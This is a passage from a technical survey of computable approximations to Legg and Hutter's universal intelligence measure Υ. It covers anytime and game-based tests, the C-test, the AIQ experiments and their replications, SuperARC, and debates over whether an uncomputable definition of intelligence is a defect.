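The test starts with an environment of complexity 1 and gives the agent one microsecond. After each environment, the tester multiplies the time by 1.5 and adjusts the complexity according to the average reward. At complexity 10, an average reward of 0.4 raises the next level to 12, and one of −0.4 lowers it to 8. No environment appears twice. The final score is the mean of the results. After 35 increases, the time allowance exceeds one second. The trials up to that point take about four seconds together, so a slow agent soon gets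 a fair chance.

Averaging creates a new way to cheat, because an agent could act at random until it is ahead and then do nothing. To prevent this, the test counts fewer cycles the longer the agent has been idle. If the agent makes ten moves in the first half of the available time and then stops, only the first five count. An agent might also try to return to easy environments by failing on purpose, but the difficulty level drops a long way only after large negative rewards, which count in the final score.

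The result doesn't approximate Υ, because the agent's performance determines which environments it meets, and the final mean weights those environments equally. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend this difference. They calculate that with weights like Υ's, about 16 environments of complexity 4 or less would receive around 95% of the total weight.

### Games with a time budget

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* restricts the environments to games that always end and have a bounded score. A game's complexity is the length of its description plus the logarithm of its expected running time when the player acts at random. Nobody has to search for a shorter program, because the description needn't be the shortest one. If the game includes a fixed opponent, the opponent's code and computing time count too, so games against strong opponents tend to get less weight.

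Existing game description languages can express less than a universal programming language, so it is much easier to guarantee that games written in them end. One of these languages describes a game like Pac-Man with a fixed-length string, in which each position sets a parameter such as the number of objects of one colour.

Each agent gets a total time budget, which it divides between learning and evaluation. Rewards during learning don't count. The agent decides when to switch to evaluation and can't switch back. Its score is the average reward of the games it then completes, or 0 if it never switches. A learner can therefore explore without a penalty, and an agent can't gain by playing badly at first to show a large improvement.

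To estimate the score, the tester draws games at random, favoring shorter and faster ones. The time budgets can follow a fixed scheme. In a round of eight games, four have the basic budget, two have twice as much, one has four times as much and one has eight times as much. Larger rounds extend this pattern, so longer budgets gradually come into use without taking up all the testing time.

### Finite-state opponents

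The predictor-evader measure, in which a predictor's level depends on how much computation time its opponents have, is uncomputable for programs in general. Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* also defines a finite version, in which both players are machines with a fixed number of states. A predictor reaches level $m$ if it learns to predict every evader with at most $m$ states. A second number, $t$, is the round after which it makes no more mistakes against any of them. Among predictors at the same level, a smaller $t$ means higher intelligence.

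An algorithm can compute both numbers, although Hibbard doesn't say so explicitly. The next round depends only on the two machines' states and each machine's last bit. If a predictor has 1,000 states and an evader has 5, there are at most $4 \times 1{,}000 \times 5 = 20{,}000$ combinations, so the game starts repeating after at most 20,000 rounds. If the tester finds no mistakes in the repeating part, the predictor has learned that evader. Hibbard proves that every finite-state predictor has a finite level, so a tester who tests the levels in increasing order will eventually reach one at which the predictor fails.

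The number of evaders grows very quickly with the number of states. An evader's table specifies a next state and a next bit for each of its $m$ states and each possible bit from the opponent, so there are $(2m)^{2m}$ possible tables. There are 256 tables for two states, 10 billion for five, and about $10^{26}$ for ten.

### Agents that the environment computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) limits the agent's resources and leaves the environments unrestricted. The agent has a fixed number of steps per cycle and a fixed number of bits of memory for its code and data. In each cycle it outputs an action and the code it will use in the next cycle, so it can rewrite itself. If it runs out of time or space, default values replace the action and code.

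Limiting only the agent's resources doesn't make the measure computable. Every agent within the limits is a program that always stops, so the best one is computable. However, the definition that picks it out is uncomputable, because it averages over a universal mixture of environments. The finite list of allowed programs contains a best one, or several equally good ones, but the definition gives no method for finding it.

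Orseau and Ring then remove the separation between agent and environment. First they let the environment read and change the agent's code and memory. For every agent, there is then an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1, so no agent can match every other agent in every environment. Next they let the environment carry out the agent's computation, which leaves only a limit on the length of the agent's initial program. The environment now determines how much computing the agent can do, so the tester no longer chooses a time limit.

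They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells and gets a utility of 1 for each time step in which a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside may destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may need to detect and avoid those patterns. This model describes a physical agent more faithfully than a fixed number of steps per cycle does, but averaging over environments still makes the score uncomputable.

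### What the limits cost

Each extra bit of code doubles the number of environment programs, so testing every program of up to 100 bits requires about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ runs. Random environments also require a lot of computation, because with two possible observations in each of 100 cycles, the tree of histories can have about $10^{30}$ branches.

Random sampling avoids most of this computation, and silent programs no longer widen its margin of error because every run now ends within a known time. However, the sample will contain few complex environments. In the language with the headers, programs with 20 or more bits of code have a total weight of about one in a million, so 10,000 draws have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

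The choice of time limit can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose a quick environment has a weight of 1/2 and responds within 10 steps, while a slow environment has a weight of 1/4 and needs 50,000 steps for each response. An environment that exceeds the limit gives no reward. A fast agent acts within 10 steps and earns 0.6 in the quick environment and 1.0 in the slow one. A slower agent needs 2,000 steps per action and earns 0.9 in the quick environment and 0.2 in the slow one. The default action earns 0.2 in the quick environment.

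| Steps per cycle | Fast agent | Thoughtful agent | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Fast |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Thoughtful |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Fast |

With a limit of 1,000 steps, the thoughtful agent never finishes deciding, and the fast agent scores higher. With 10,000 steps, the thoughtful agent finishes and takes the lead. With 100,000 steps, the slow environment starts to give rewards, and the fast agent leads again. Programs with a combined weight of 1/4 may need even more time, and they could change the order once more.

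Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of agents in which each version scores higher than the last under the time limit but lower without it. In an example with ten tasks, the original agent solves all of them, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes the agent fast enough at one task for it to count, but unable to solve another. After five updates, without any cheating, the bounded score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss.

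### Computable but hard to compute

Some bounded measures use $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps, where $t$ is a fixed polynomial in the length of $x$. An algorithm can compute $K^t(x)$ by trying all programs up to the length of one that contains $x$ verbatim, but for a string of 1,000 bits there are more than $2^{1000}$ programs to try.

In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass connected the search for a faster method to cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on randomly chosen inputs. Secure encryption and digital signatures require such functions. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is hard to compute on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm computes the wrong value for a noticeable share of strings.

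For one direction, consider a function that takes a length and a program of that length, runs the program for $t$ steps, and outputs the length and whatever the program printed. This function is easy to compute. Reversing it means finding a program of a given length that prints a given string within $t$ steps. Anyone who could do this efficiently could find $K^t$ by trying each length from the shortest up. So if $K^t$ is hard to compute, the function is hard to reverse at least some of the time, and a standard construction turns it into a full one-way function.

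The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which can be built from any one-way function. They stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. The output has low $K^t$ because the seed and the generator's code describe it, while a truly random string almost always has high $K^t$. An efficient algorithm for $K^t$ would therefore distinguish the two and break the generator. The full proof needs a more careful construction, because the algorithm may be wrong on some strings.

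Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, though nobody has proved it. If they do exist, no efficient algorithm computes $K^t$ correctly for nearly all strings. A tester who weights each environment by the length of its shortest time-limited description therefore probably has no efficient general method for finding that length. A score that sums over programs avoids this search, because the tester can read each program's length directly.

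### The distance from the unbounded score

The bounded score is computable, but it is a different quantity from Υ. How the two compare depends on what happens when time runs out. If a time-out ends the interaction and the agent keeps the reward it has earned, the bounded score never exceeds Υ and rises towards it as the time limit increases, just as the running total does. This assumes that no reward is negative and that both scores use the same programs and discounting.

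With default actions, the bounded score can also be too high. For example, an agent might compute for 2,000 steps and then always press the wrong button. Under a limit of 1,000 steps, the tester enters the default action instead. If that happens to be the right button, the agent scores higher than it would with more time.

The bounded score gets arbitrarily close to the unbounded one as the time limit rises, but no computable rule gives a sufficient limit for every accuracy. A tester with such a rule could decide whether any program $q$ halts, by the same argument as for the running total. So a tester who knows a bounded score to ten decimal places has no general way to find out how many of those digits match the unbounded score.

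## Tests built on sampled environments

Researchers were basing tests on bounded complexity before Legg and Hutter defined Υ. The earliest example here is the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published in 1998. It uses letter series like those in IQ tests, but a computer generates each series and calculates its complexity.

### The C-test

*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives sample items. The series a, d, g, j, … has complexity 9, and the answer is m, because each step skips two letters. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … has complexity 12. It interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, so the next letter is g.

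These numbers come from a variant of Levin's Kt, so they are computable, but finding them takes a lot of computation because the test designer has to rule out every program with a lower value. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than 2 trillion program runs. If the number of runs grows by the same factor with every symbol, a 30-symbol program would need about $4 \times 10^{24}$.

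The C-test also leaves out action. The test-taker predicts the next letter but can't influence what comes after, and so never has to explore. For this reason, Legg and Veness don't regard the C-test as a complete test of intelligence. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) raise another problem in *Comparing humans and AI agents*. They infer that fairly simple programs could do well on C-tests, because such programs can score well on IQ tests.

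### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness's test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), avoids the search for the shortest program by sampling environment programs at random and averaging the agent's results. The programs are written in BF, a language whose eight symbols move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read, write, and start or end a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that writes a random number. In each cycle, the environment program's input tape holds the agent's latest and earlier actions. The first symbol the program writes is the reward, scaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the second is the observation. In the main experiments, a cell can hold any of five values.

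For example, the program `,..` reads the agent's action and writes it twice, as the reward and as the observation. If the values 0 to 4 map evenly onto the reward range, an agent that always chooses 4 gets a reward of 100 in every cycle.

Another random bit determines whether the test reverses the sign of all rewards. With the sign reversed, always choosing 4 in this environment gives −100, which cancels out the score from the unreversed version. Any agent that ignores its rewards behaves identically in both versions, so its scores also cancel out and its expected AIQ is 0. Υ has no such baseline, since even an agent that acts at random collects some reward under it.

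The environment program can run for 1,000 computation steps per cycle. Its turn ends immediately if it attempts to write more than the reward and the observation, so a program stuck in a loop that writes forever still produces both. With this rule, about 90% of programs produce them within the limit in every cycle. Legg and Veness discard the others, along with programs that lack an instruction to read or to write.

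Long programs are surprisingly common in this sample. If the nine symbols and an end marker are equally likely, about 12% of programs ($0.9^{20}$) have at least 20 symbols before the end marker. Legg and Veness generated 200,000 usable programs, and a substantial share had 20 symbols or more. They thought programs with fewer than five symbols made dull environments, but by 30 symbols there were many they could not understand. But a long program can still define a simple environment, and the test never reveals an environment's true complexity.

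To get more information from each run, the test groups programs by length and by certain patterns of symbols. It samples most heavily from groups with large weights and widely varying results, then corrects for the uneven sampling when it computes the average. This made the test roughly four times as efficient. When Legg and Veness tested one of the learning agents this way, the share of runs that used programs of up to 10 symbols fell from almost 40% to 20%.

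### How the agents ranked

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. Random ignores everything. Freq tracks the average reward for each action but ignores observations. Q(0) is the basic form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. Q(λ) also gives credit to earlier actions when a reward arrives, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate as well. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI that learns a model of limited size and plans by simulating possible futures.

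Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except the tests of MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation. Legg and Veness tried many settings for each agent and reported the best. After 100,000 cycles per program, the agents ranked in the order above, from Random at the bottom to MC-AIXI at the top, as Legg and Veness had expected.

In shorter runs the scores fell, because the agents had less time to learn. MC-AIXI also lost its position in the ranking, while the other agents stayed in the same order. Its model seems to learn slowly, and Legg and Veness's first attempts to make it as strong on short runs failed. They also suspect that 100,000 cycles may be too few for some of the more complicated agents to reach their best score. The ranking therefore depends on the length of the test, a parameter that Υ doesn't have.

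They also varied MC-AIXI's settings, using 50,000 cycles per program. Simulating more futures consistently raised its score. Increasing the model's depth, which is roughly how much recent history it can use, seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, but the error bars were too wide to be sure.

Any result of this kind depends on the reference machine, so Legg and Veness varied theirs. They gave the cells 2, 10 or 20 possible values, used more cells for the observation, and swapped the positions of reward and observation. Learning took longer with more actions and observations, but they describe the results as qualitatively the same. These are small changes to one language, BF, and they acknowledge that it is a single data point and that other reference machines still need to be tested.

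### What the discarded programs could hide

Legg and Veness also raised the limit on computation per cycle and saw no measurable effect. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much reward the agents would get from programs that are still too slow for the higher limit.

The following calculation is an illustration and isn't in their paper. Suppose that the discarded programs make up a tenth of the sampled weight and should count towards the score. Let $A$ be an agent's average on the programs that ran, and $U$ its unknown average on the rest. The full score is then

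$$0.9A + 0.1U$$

Since $U$ can be anything from −100 to 100, the full score lies between $0.9A - 10$ and $0.9A + 10$. For an agent with an average of 50, that is between 35 and 55. The unknown part can change the difference between two agents' full scores by up to 20 points, so a lead in average score on the programs that ran is certain to hold only if it exceeds about 22 points.

The extremes of this range are unlikely. To average −100 on the discarded programs, an agent would have to learn to do the worst possible thing under both normal and reversed rewards. If silence counts as 0, a program that never answers adds 0 to every agent's score. When all the discarded programs are like that, each full score is $0.9A$ and the agents' ranking doesn't change.

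The risk comes from programs that would eventually answer. Raising the limit admits some of these but had no measurable effect, which suggests that they are either rare or yield scores similar to those from the other programs. Legg and Veness don't state how far they raised the limit, and programs that exceed the new one could still change the scores.

### Reproducing the scores

Ondřej Vadinský of the University of Economics in Prague repeated the experiments with newly sampled programs. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) lists how far his best score for each agent differed from the original, with confidence intervals.

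| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The first four agents' scores differed from the original ones by about a point at most, on a scale from −100 to 100. Some of these differences are larger than sampling error alone would explain. MC-AIXI did better than in the original on short runs and worse on long ones, but Vadinský didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it. The agents ranked in the same order by their best scores as in the original.

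In one robustness check, Vadinský changed the number of possible actions, and the ranking of the agents changed too. With more actions, every agent except Freq scored lower, and MC-AIXI's score fell the most. He had kept the same settings for all versions of the machine, so the agents may have been too finely tuned to five actions. Changing the size of the observation had little effect except on MC-AIXI.

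Vadinský tried 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI and found that they strongly affected its score. At 100,000 cycles, versions that looked only one step ahead averaged 39.8, and those that looked further averaged 49.5. Among the latter, versions that explored less over time averaged 50.6, against 42.5 for those that kept exploring at a fixed rate. Scores differed more between settings of one agent than between the agents' overall results. A tester who tries only one configuration of an unfamiliar agent could therefore badly underrate it.

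In the full paper, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) concludes that the test seems reliable but is sensitive to its settings and depends on the reference machine. Because the agents' scores differ so little, he also suspects the test may not be complex enough.

A low maximum achievable score could contribute to these small differences. If an environment's rewards don't depend on the agent, its normal and reversed versions cancel out and add 0 to every agent's score. If such environments made up 40% of the weight, for example, no agent could score above 60. Vadinský lists the gap between the theoretical and achievable maximums as one difficulty in interpreting AIQ scores.

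Later runs included newer learning methods. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared Q-learning with two neural-network agents, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). Given enough training time, all three reached comparable maximum scores. The neural agents started lower, and PPO learned faster than Vanilla Policy Gradient, so their scores differed in short runs. Vadinský and Zeman take the results' agreement with earlier research as evidence that the test is useful. The similar maximum scores also fit Vadinský's suspicion that the environments are too simple to show what a stronger learner can do. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

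### Twenty people against Q-learning

The agents in the AIQ experiments were all programs. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and Q-learning the same test, a simplified version of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test without its adaptive difficulty or limits on response time.

The player moves between cells on a screen, and so do two other characters, Good and Evil. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. Each repeats a fixed sequence of moves. The player sees everything but isn't told which character is which. The test had seven exercises, each with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves. The exercises total 350 moves and take a person roughly 20 minutes.

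Twenty staff members and PhD students from a university department took the test, and Q-learning played the same 20 sets of exercises. On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

With only 20 people, this doesn't show that people and Q-learning are equally good. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from people leading by about 0.05 to Q-learning leading by about 0.09. But if people were far better at such tasks, the test would have shown it.

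Q-learning and people both did worse when the sequence of moves was more complex. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the sequence with a standard program, which shortened one sequence of 26 moves to 19 characters. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people. The correlation may be weaker for people because their memory can't be reset between exercises.

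Insa-Cabrera and colleagues helped Q-learning by choosing its two main parameters in advance from 400 combinations, testing each combination in 1,000 practice sessions of 10,000 steps. They don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they conclude that the test isn't general enough. They blame the weighting, which favours simple patterns over rich interaction, and propose giving more weight to environments that reward social skills and knowledge built up over time. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

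Dowe and Hernández-Orallo offer further explanations, including the low complexity of the patterns, the absence of noise and the lack of adaptive difficulty. They think the prototype may well be universal, in that any kind of agent can take it, but that it doesn't measure intelligence properly. They also stress that the way a task is presented affects scores. People would typically score much better on an exercise shown as coloured squares than on the same exercise shown as a string of characters, although both contain the same information.

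These explanations are plausible, but they all assume that people are more intelligent than Q-learning and that a good test must score them higher. Legg and Hutter didn't assume this about Υ and were unsure how people would score. If designers adjust the weights until familiar agents rank in the expected order, that ranking is no longer evidence that the test works. The evidence would have to come from agents that weren't used in the adjustment.

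### SuperARC and a second AIQ

SuperARC, a 2025 test for language models, returns to the idea behind the C-test. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes it as a measure of how well a system finds short programs that explain data and predict what comes next. Hector Zenil's team gave leading models tasks such as continuing short sequences and working out what had produced them.

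According to the announcement, the models mostly gave trivial "print" answers. Asked for a program that outputs 0101010101, for example, such a model would write a command to print those ten digits rather than one to print "01" five times. Newer versions of a model sometimes did worse than older ones. The team concluded that the models showed no clear progress towards general intelligence or superintelligence.

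If a model proposes a short program, a tester can run it for a limited time and check the output, but can't in general show that no shorter program would produce the same output. For most random strings, the right answer is a command that prints the string, so a fair test needs data for which the designers already know a short program.

The announcement includes praise from two academics. Gary Marcus says the study fits what he has argued for years about language models, and Mark Bishop finds its arguments compelling. Comments that a university chooses for its own press release are weak evidence of how the wider field received the work. Zenil founded a company that, according to the release, applies superintelligence to healthcare, and the study recommends combining machine learning with symbolic methods rather than relying on language models alone. The results date from April 2025 and don't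 cover later models.

Another 2025 proposal, Pereyda and Holder's *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, has the same initials as Legg and Veness's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. Pereyda and Holder cite Υ and the earlier AIQ as forerunners, but their score doesn't approximate Υ. They place existing tests in a space according to each test's complexity and how much it differs from the others. The tests enclose a volume in this space, and the agent's results shrink that volume. The remaining volume is the agent's score, so a benchmark of ten near-identical games should add little.

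Their ideal definition of complexity resembles measuring a task's difficulty by the simplest agent that solves it. They take the length of the shortest description of an agent that reaches each level of performance, then average over all levels. If 10 bits are enough for any score up to half the maximum and every higher score takes 50 bits, the complexity is 30. They note that no one can compute this in practice and use approximations instead.

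Pereyda and Holder object that random sampling rarely produces a complex environment and that the individual programs mean nothing to the tester. The first objection is too strong for BF, where long programs are fairly common, though many of them may define simple environments. The second is fair, because nobody can work out what an agent can do from an AIQ score of 45.

### Large errors behind a small average

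An agent can fail completely in a rare environment with little effect on its average score over sampled programs. If an environment has a weight of one in a million, an agent that gets the worst possible result there instead of the best loses only 0.0002 AIQ points.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, analyse a similar effect in prediction rather than in the scoring of agents. Their predictors can't influence what they observe, unlike the agents in Suwandi's analysis. Li and Teng start from a proposal to train neural networks on the output of random programs with limited length and running time. A perfectly trained network would predict like the weighted mixture of all the programs, and they ask what happens when training falls slightly short.

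Let $\eta$ be the network's expected extra loss in bits over the whole sequence, compared with the perfect mixture, when the sources of the data follow the training weights. For a source with weight $w$, they prove that the total squared prediction error is at most about

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The first term remains even for the perfect mixture. With $w = 2^{-20}$, it contributes about 22. If $\eta$ is only a thousandth of a bit, the second term adds about 1,150.

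Li and Teng also show that errors of this order can occur. Suppose a source always produces the same sequence, and the mixture gives the beginning of this sequence a probability of $2^{-20}$. Suppose also that the predictor is changed to treat the next 1,048 bits after this beginning as coin tosses. Under the mixture, the change adds at most one bit of loss per prediction, but only with a probability of about one in a million, so the expected total increase is less than a thousandth of a bit. The source, however, always produces this beginning, so each of the 1,048 predictions adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 524.

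As in Suwandi's result, infinitely many sources in the universal mixture allow errors of this order, though not necessarily with the same predictor. When Li and Teng average over sources with the training weights, the extra error is only of order $\eta$. They suggest this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks and still fail on rare tasks.

The guarantee weakens gradually as the test data move away from the training data. If no source is more than $C$ times as common in testing as it was in training, the average error is at most of order $\log C + C\eta$. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks, because giving those tasks more weight reduces the error that a small average can hide.

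## Whether an uncomputable definition is a defect

Every working test replaces Υ with something a computer can finish calculating. A critic could take this as a sign that Υ is the wrong definition. Legg and Hutter disagree, while other researchers have proposed definitions that they say avoid the problem.

### Definitions and tests

Legg and Hutter defend Υ by an analogy with randomness. An infinite bit sequence is random, in Per Martin-Löf's sense, if it has no significant regularity. Equivalently, no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a fixed set of statistical tests.

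If we defined a random sequence as one that passes those tests, someone could build a patterned sequence that passes them all. For example, the sequence 0 1 10 11 100 101… lists the binary numbers in order, so a few lines of code can generate it, yet in the long run it contains every block of digits as often as coin tosses would. Legg and Hutter conclude that we should define a concept in its strongest form, accept that our tests fall short of it, and work on better tests.

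Part of this carries over to intelligence. A programmer who is given a fixed list of test environments can store good actions for each of them in an agent that fails in all other environments.

But a patterned sequence that passes a million tests is no more random than one that passes none. Υ is different because it is a weighted sum, so an agent that does perfectly in environments with 99% of the total weight can lose at most the remaining 1%. Legg and Hutter also don't object to stored answers in principle. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter respond that they don't care how an agent works inside if it really succeeds in a wide range of environments.

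Testers can also get positive results for intelligence that they can't get for randomness. A randomness test can reveal a pattern, but passing it never proves that there is none. For a computable agent, the running total can prove that Υ is above 0.4, though in general there is no way to prove that it is below 0.5.

The analogy is a good answer to the claim that a definition must also be a test. It doesn't show that Υ is a good definition of intelligence, since an uncomputable formula can still measure the wrong thing.

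### Must an ideal be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter accept an uncomputable ideal agent only if it is at least limit computable, because otherwise it "would be useless to guide practical research". They state this for agents, but we can also apply it to the score of a computable agent.

| Version of the score | Limit computable? |
|---|---|
| All semimeasures, recursive value, no negative rewards | Yes, and also approximable from below |
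| The same, with negative rewards | Yes |
| Score divided by the best attainable score | Yes |
| Only environments that always answer | Unproved, and doubtful on some machines |
| All semimeasures, iterative value | Unproved, and doubtful on some machines |

Legg and Hutter's own wording includes only environments that always produce an output, so it is one of the doubtful versions. With the iterative value, a near-optimal AIXI can also fail the criterion, unless its lifetime is fixed and finite.

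The criterion assumes that an ideal can guide research only if more computation eventually gets us closer to it, which seems too strict. Legg and Veness were already testing MC-AIXI in 2011, four years before Leike and Hutter worked out which versions of AIXI are limit computable. A program that prints 0.9 for a trillion years before settling on 0.2 would also meet the criterion, though it would be useless in practice. The criterion works better as a reason to choose between two similar definitions. The recursive and iterative values agree whenever the environment keeps responding, so we lose little by choosing the one that a computer can approximate.

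### The argument from natural selection

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* objects that intelligence must be verifiable, meaning that someone with limited computing resources can measure it. The argument has four premises:

1. A measure of intelligence should fit real intelligent agents, such as people.
2. Natural selection produced human intelligence.
3. Selection can only produce a property that nature can measure, and nature's computing resources are limited.
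4. Nobody can measure Υ with limited resources, because simulating a random environment program takes far too long on average.

If all four are true, Υ isn't the property that evolved in people.

Premise 3 is the weakest, because selection can produce intelligence without measuring it. Selection needs only a rough local proxy, the number of descendants each variant leaves in its own environment, and intelligence can increase wherever it helps a variant leave more of them. The proxy is clearly not the same as intelligence, since by number of offspring, as Legg and Hutter remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Similarly, a chess program trained by self-play can become stronger against opponents it has never met, although training uses only the results of the games played and nobody calculates how the program would do against every possible opponent.

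This reply does not explain why success in a few ancestral environments should correlate with success across all computable ones, and perhaps it doesn't. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high under Υ. If they are right, the objection could be made from premise 1 alone, without premise 3, because a measure on which people do poorly would fit them badly.

The author also considers the possibility that the correct measure is easy to compute but a human-level agent is almost impossible to find with a short program and scarce resources. Evolution's success would then need the anthropic explanation that only worlds where it succeeded contain observers. This possibility also weakens the original argument, because if such luck can explain human intelligence, the fact that it evolved is poor evidence that nature could measure it.

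As a remedy, the author suggests replacing the universal weighting with the closest one that allows efficient prediction, but isn't convinced that this would be conceptually correct.

### Should the definition include limited resources?

Pei Wang, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines it as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter quote both definitions and call the resource limits either superfluous or wrong. If the limits are unavoidable, every agent has them anyway and the definition needn't mention them. If they aren't, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say the resulting machines weren't intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that we wouldn't call a rat with human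 abilities more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain.

Time limits are not superfluous, because they affect how agents rank. Under Υ, a fast program and a very slow one tie if they choose the same actions. Legg and Hutter could reply that the slow program would miss its turns in a world that doesn't wait, but that would add a time limit per cycle to the measure.

The example of the powerful computer is a good objection to a fixed cap on computation, but a weaker one to Wang's definition, which is about coping when resources fall short of what a problem requires. A more powerful machine would also face that situation, with harder problems. The rat is a convincing example for brain size, but Fox's example of a ChatGPT that takes a year for every reply suggests that people do care about speed.

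Legg and Hutter are also less strict about environments than about agents. To turn Υ into a test, they suggest replacing $K$ with Levin's Kt or Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, both of which account for running time. They find this intuitively reasonable, because we wouldn't usually call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. By that reasoning, running time belongs in the definition of a simple environment for more than practical reasons.

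Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, finds Wang's argument convincing. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe contains at most $10^{90}$ bits and has performed at most $10^{120}$ operations. He proposes a measure based on finite-state machines instead of Turing machines.

Accepting Wang's definition wouldn't by itself make the measure computable, because it limits only the agent.

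### Bennett's weakness

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes AIXI's incomputability to its preference for the shortest programs that reproduce its past experience. Bennett's learner instead looks for the weakest set of rules that fits its examples, meaning the set that is least specific and applies to the most cases.

Bennett explains this with chess. A list of all possible games describes chess completely, but each entry applies to only one game. The rules of chess describe the same set of games, and each rule applies to all of them, so the rules are much weaker. Someone who had only memorised games would be a mimic, while someone who had worked out the rules would understand chess. Suppose two sets of rules fit all the examples so far, but one is enough for 3 tasks and the other for 20. Bennett's learner chooses the second, even if it takes longer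 to write down.

Bennett reports a proof that choosing the weakest rules is necessary and sufficient for maximising intelligence in his setting, while choosing the shortest description isn't necessary. In his experiments, weakness also did substantially better than description length. He concedes that finding the weakest rules takes a lot of computation, and suggests adding domain-specific knowledge to make it manageable.

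Bennett's proposal is computable because he assumes that a finite number of basic programs is enough to describe a task, so an algorithm can go through all the combinations. Description length is also computable under that assumption, and his experiments compute it. Weakness may well be a better guide to learning than length, but the proposal would be computable with either.

He also claims that weakness is objective, because the agent is part of reality, with no reference machine between them. But someone still has to choose the basic programs that describe reality, and a different choice could change which rules count as weak, much as a different reference machine changes which programs are short.

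### Intelligence as outputs per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, keeps Kolmogorov complexity and argues that its incomputability does no harm. For a system $S$ he defines

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where $C(S)$ is the length of the system's full description and $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one hardly shortens the shortest program for the other. A system "knows" a domain if $N$ grows without limit as the domain grows while $C$ stays fixed.

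Multiplication shows the difference between knowing and memorising. A table of one-digit products takes about 700 bits and has a density $\mathcal{I}$ of about 0.01. A table for numbers of up to three digits has a million entries of about 20 bits each, so its density is around one in a million. The school method for long multiplication takes about 800 bits, by Choi's estimate, and works for numbers of any length. Its density for $n$-digit numbers is about $6.6n/800$, which is 0.008 for one digit and 8.3 for a thousand digits.

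The definition of independence uses $K$, but Choi argues that we don't need its value for any particular output. Most long inputs are incompressible, and the outputs for two unrelated inputs share only one short rule, so most pairs of outputs are nearly independent. He concludes that a system knows its domain if and only if it repeatedly applies a rule of fixed size.

The general idea is sound, since a counting argument can show that most strings have a high $K$ without computing $K$ for any of them. But Choi's conclusion is too strong. He assumes that a short rule can't turn a complex input into a simple output, and many short rules do. For example, a program can apply one fixed rule to each digit of a number in turn and report whether the number contains an even or odd number of ones. It has only two possible outputs, however complex the number is.

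The conclusion therefore also needs the premise that the rule preserves most of the information in its input. We can verify this for multiplication. But by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always determine whether an arbitrary program's number of different outputs grows without limit, because that is a question about what the program does.

Choi's measure also has a different purpose from Υ. It does not depend on whether the outputs are correct, and he concedes that a truly random source technically meets his criterion. He calls the two measures complementary because his describes what a fixed mechanism can do in one domain, while Υ describes how well an agent performs across many environments.

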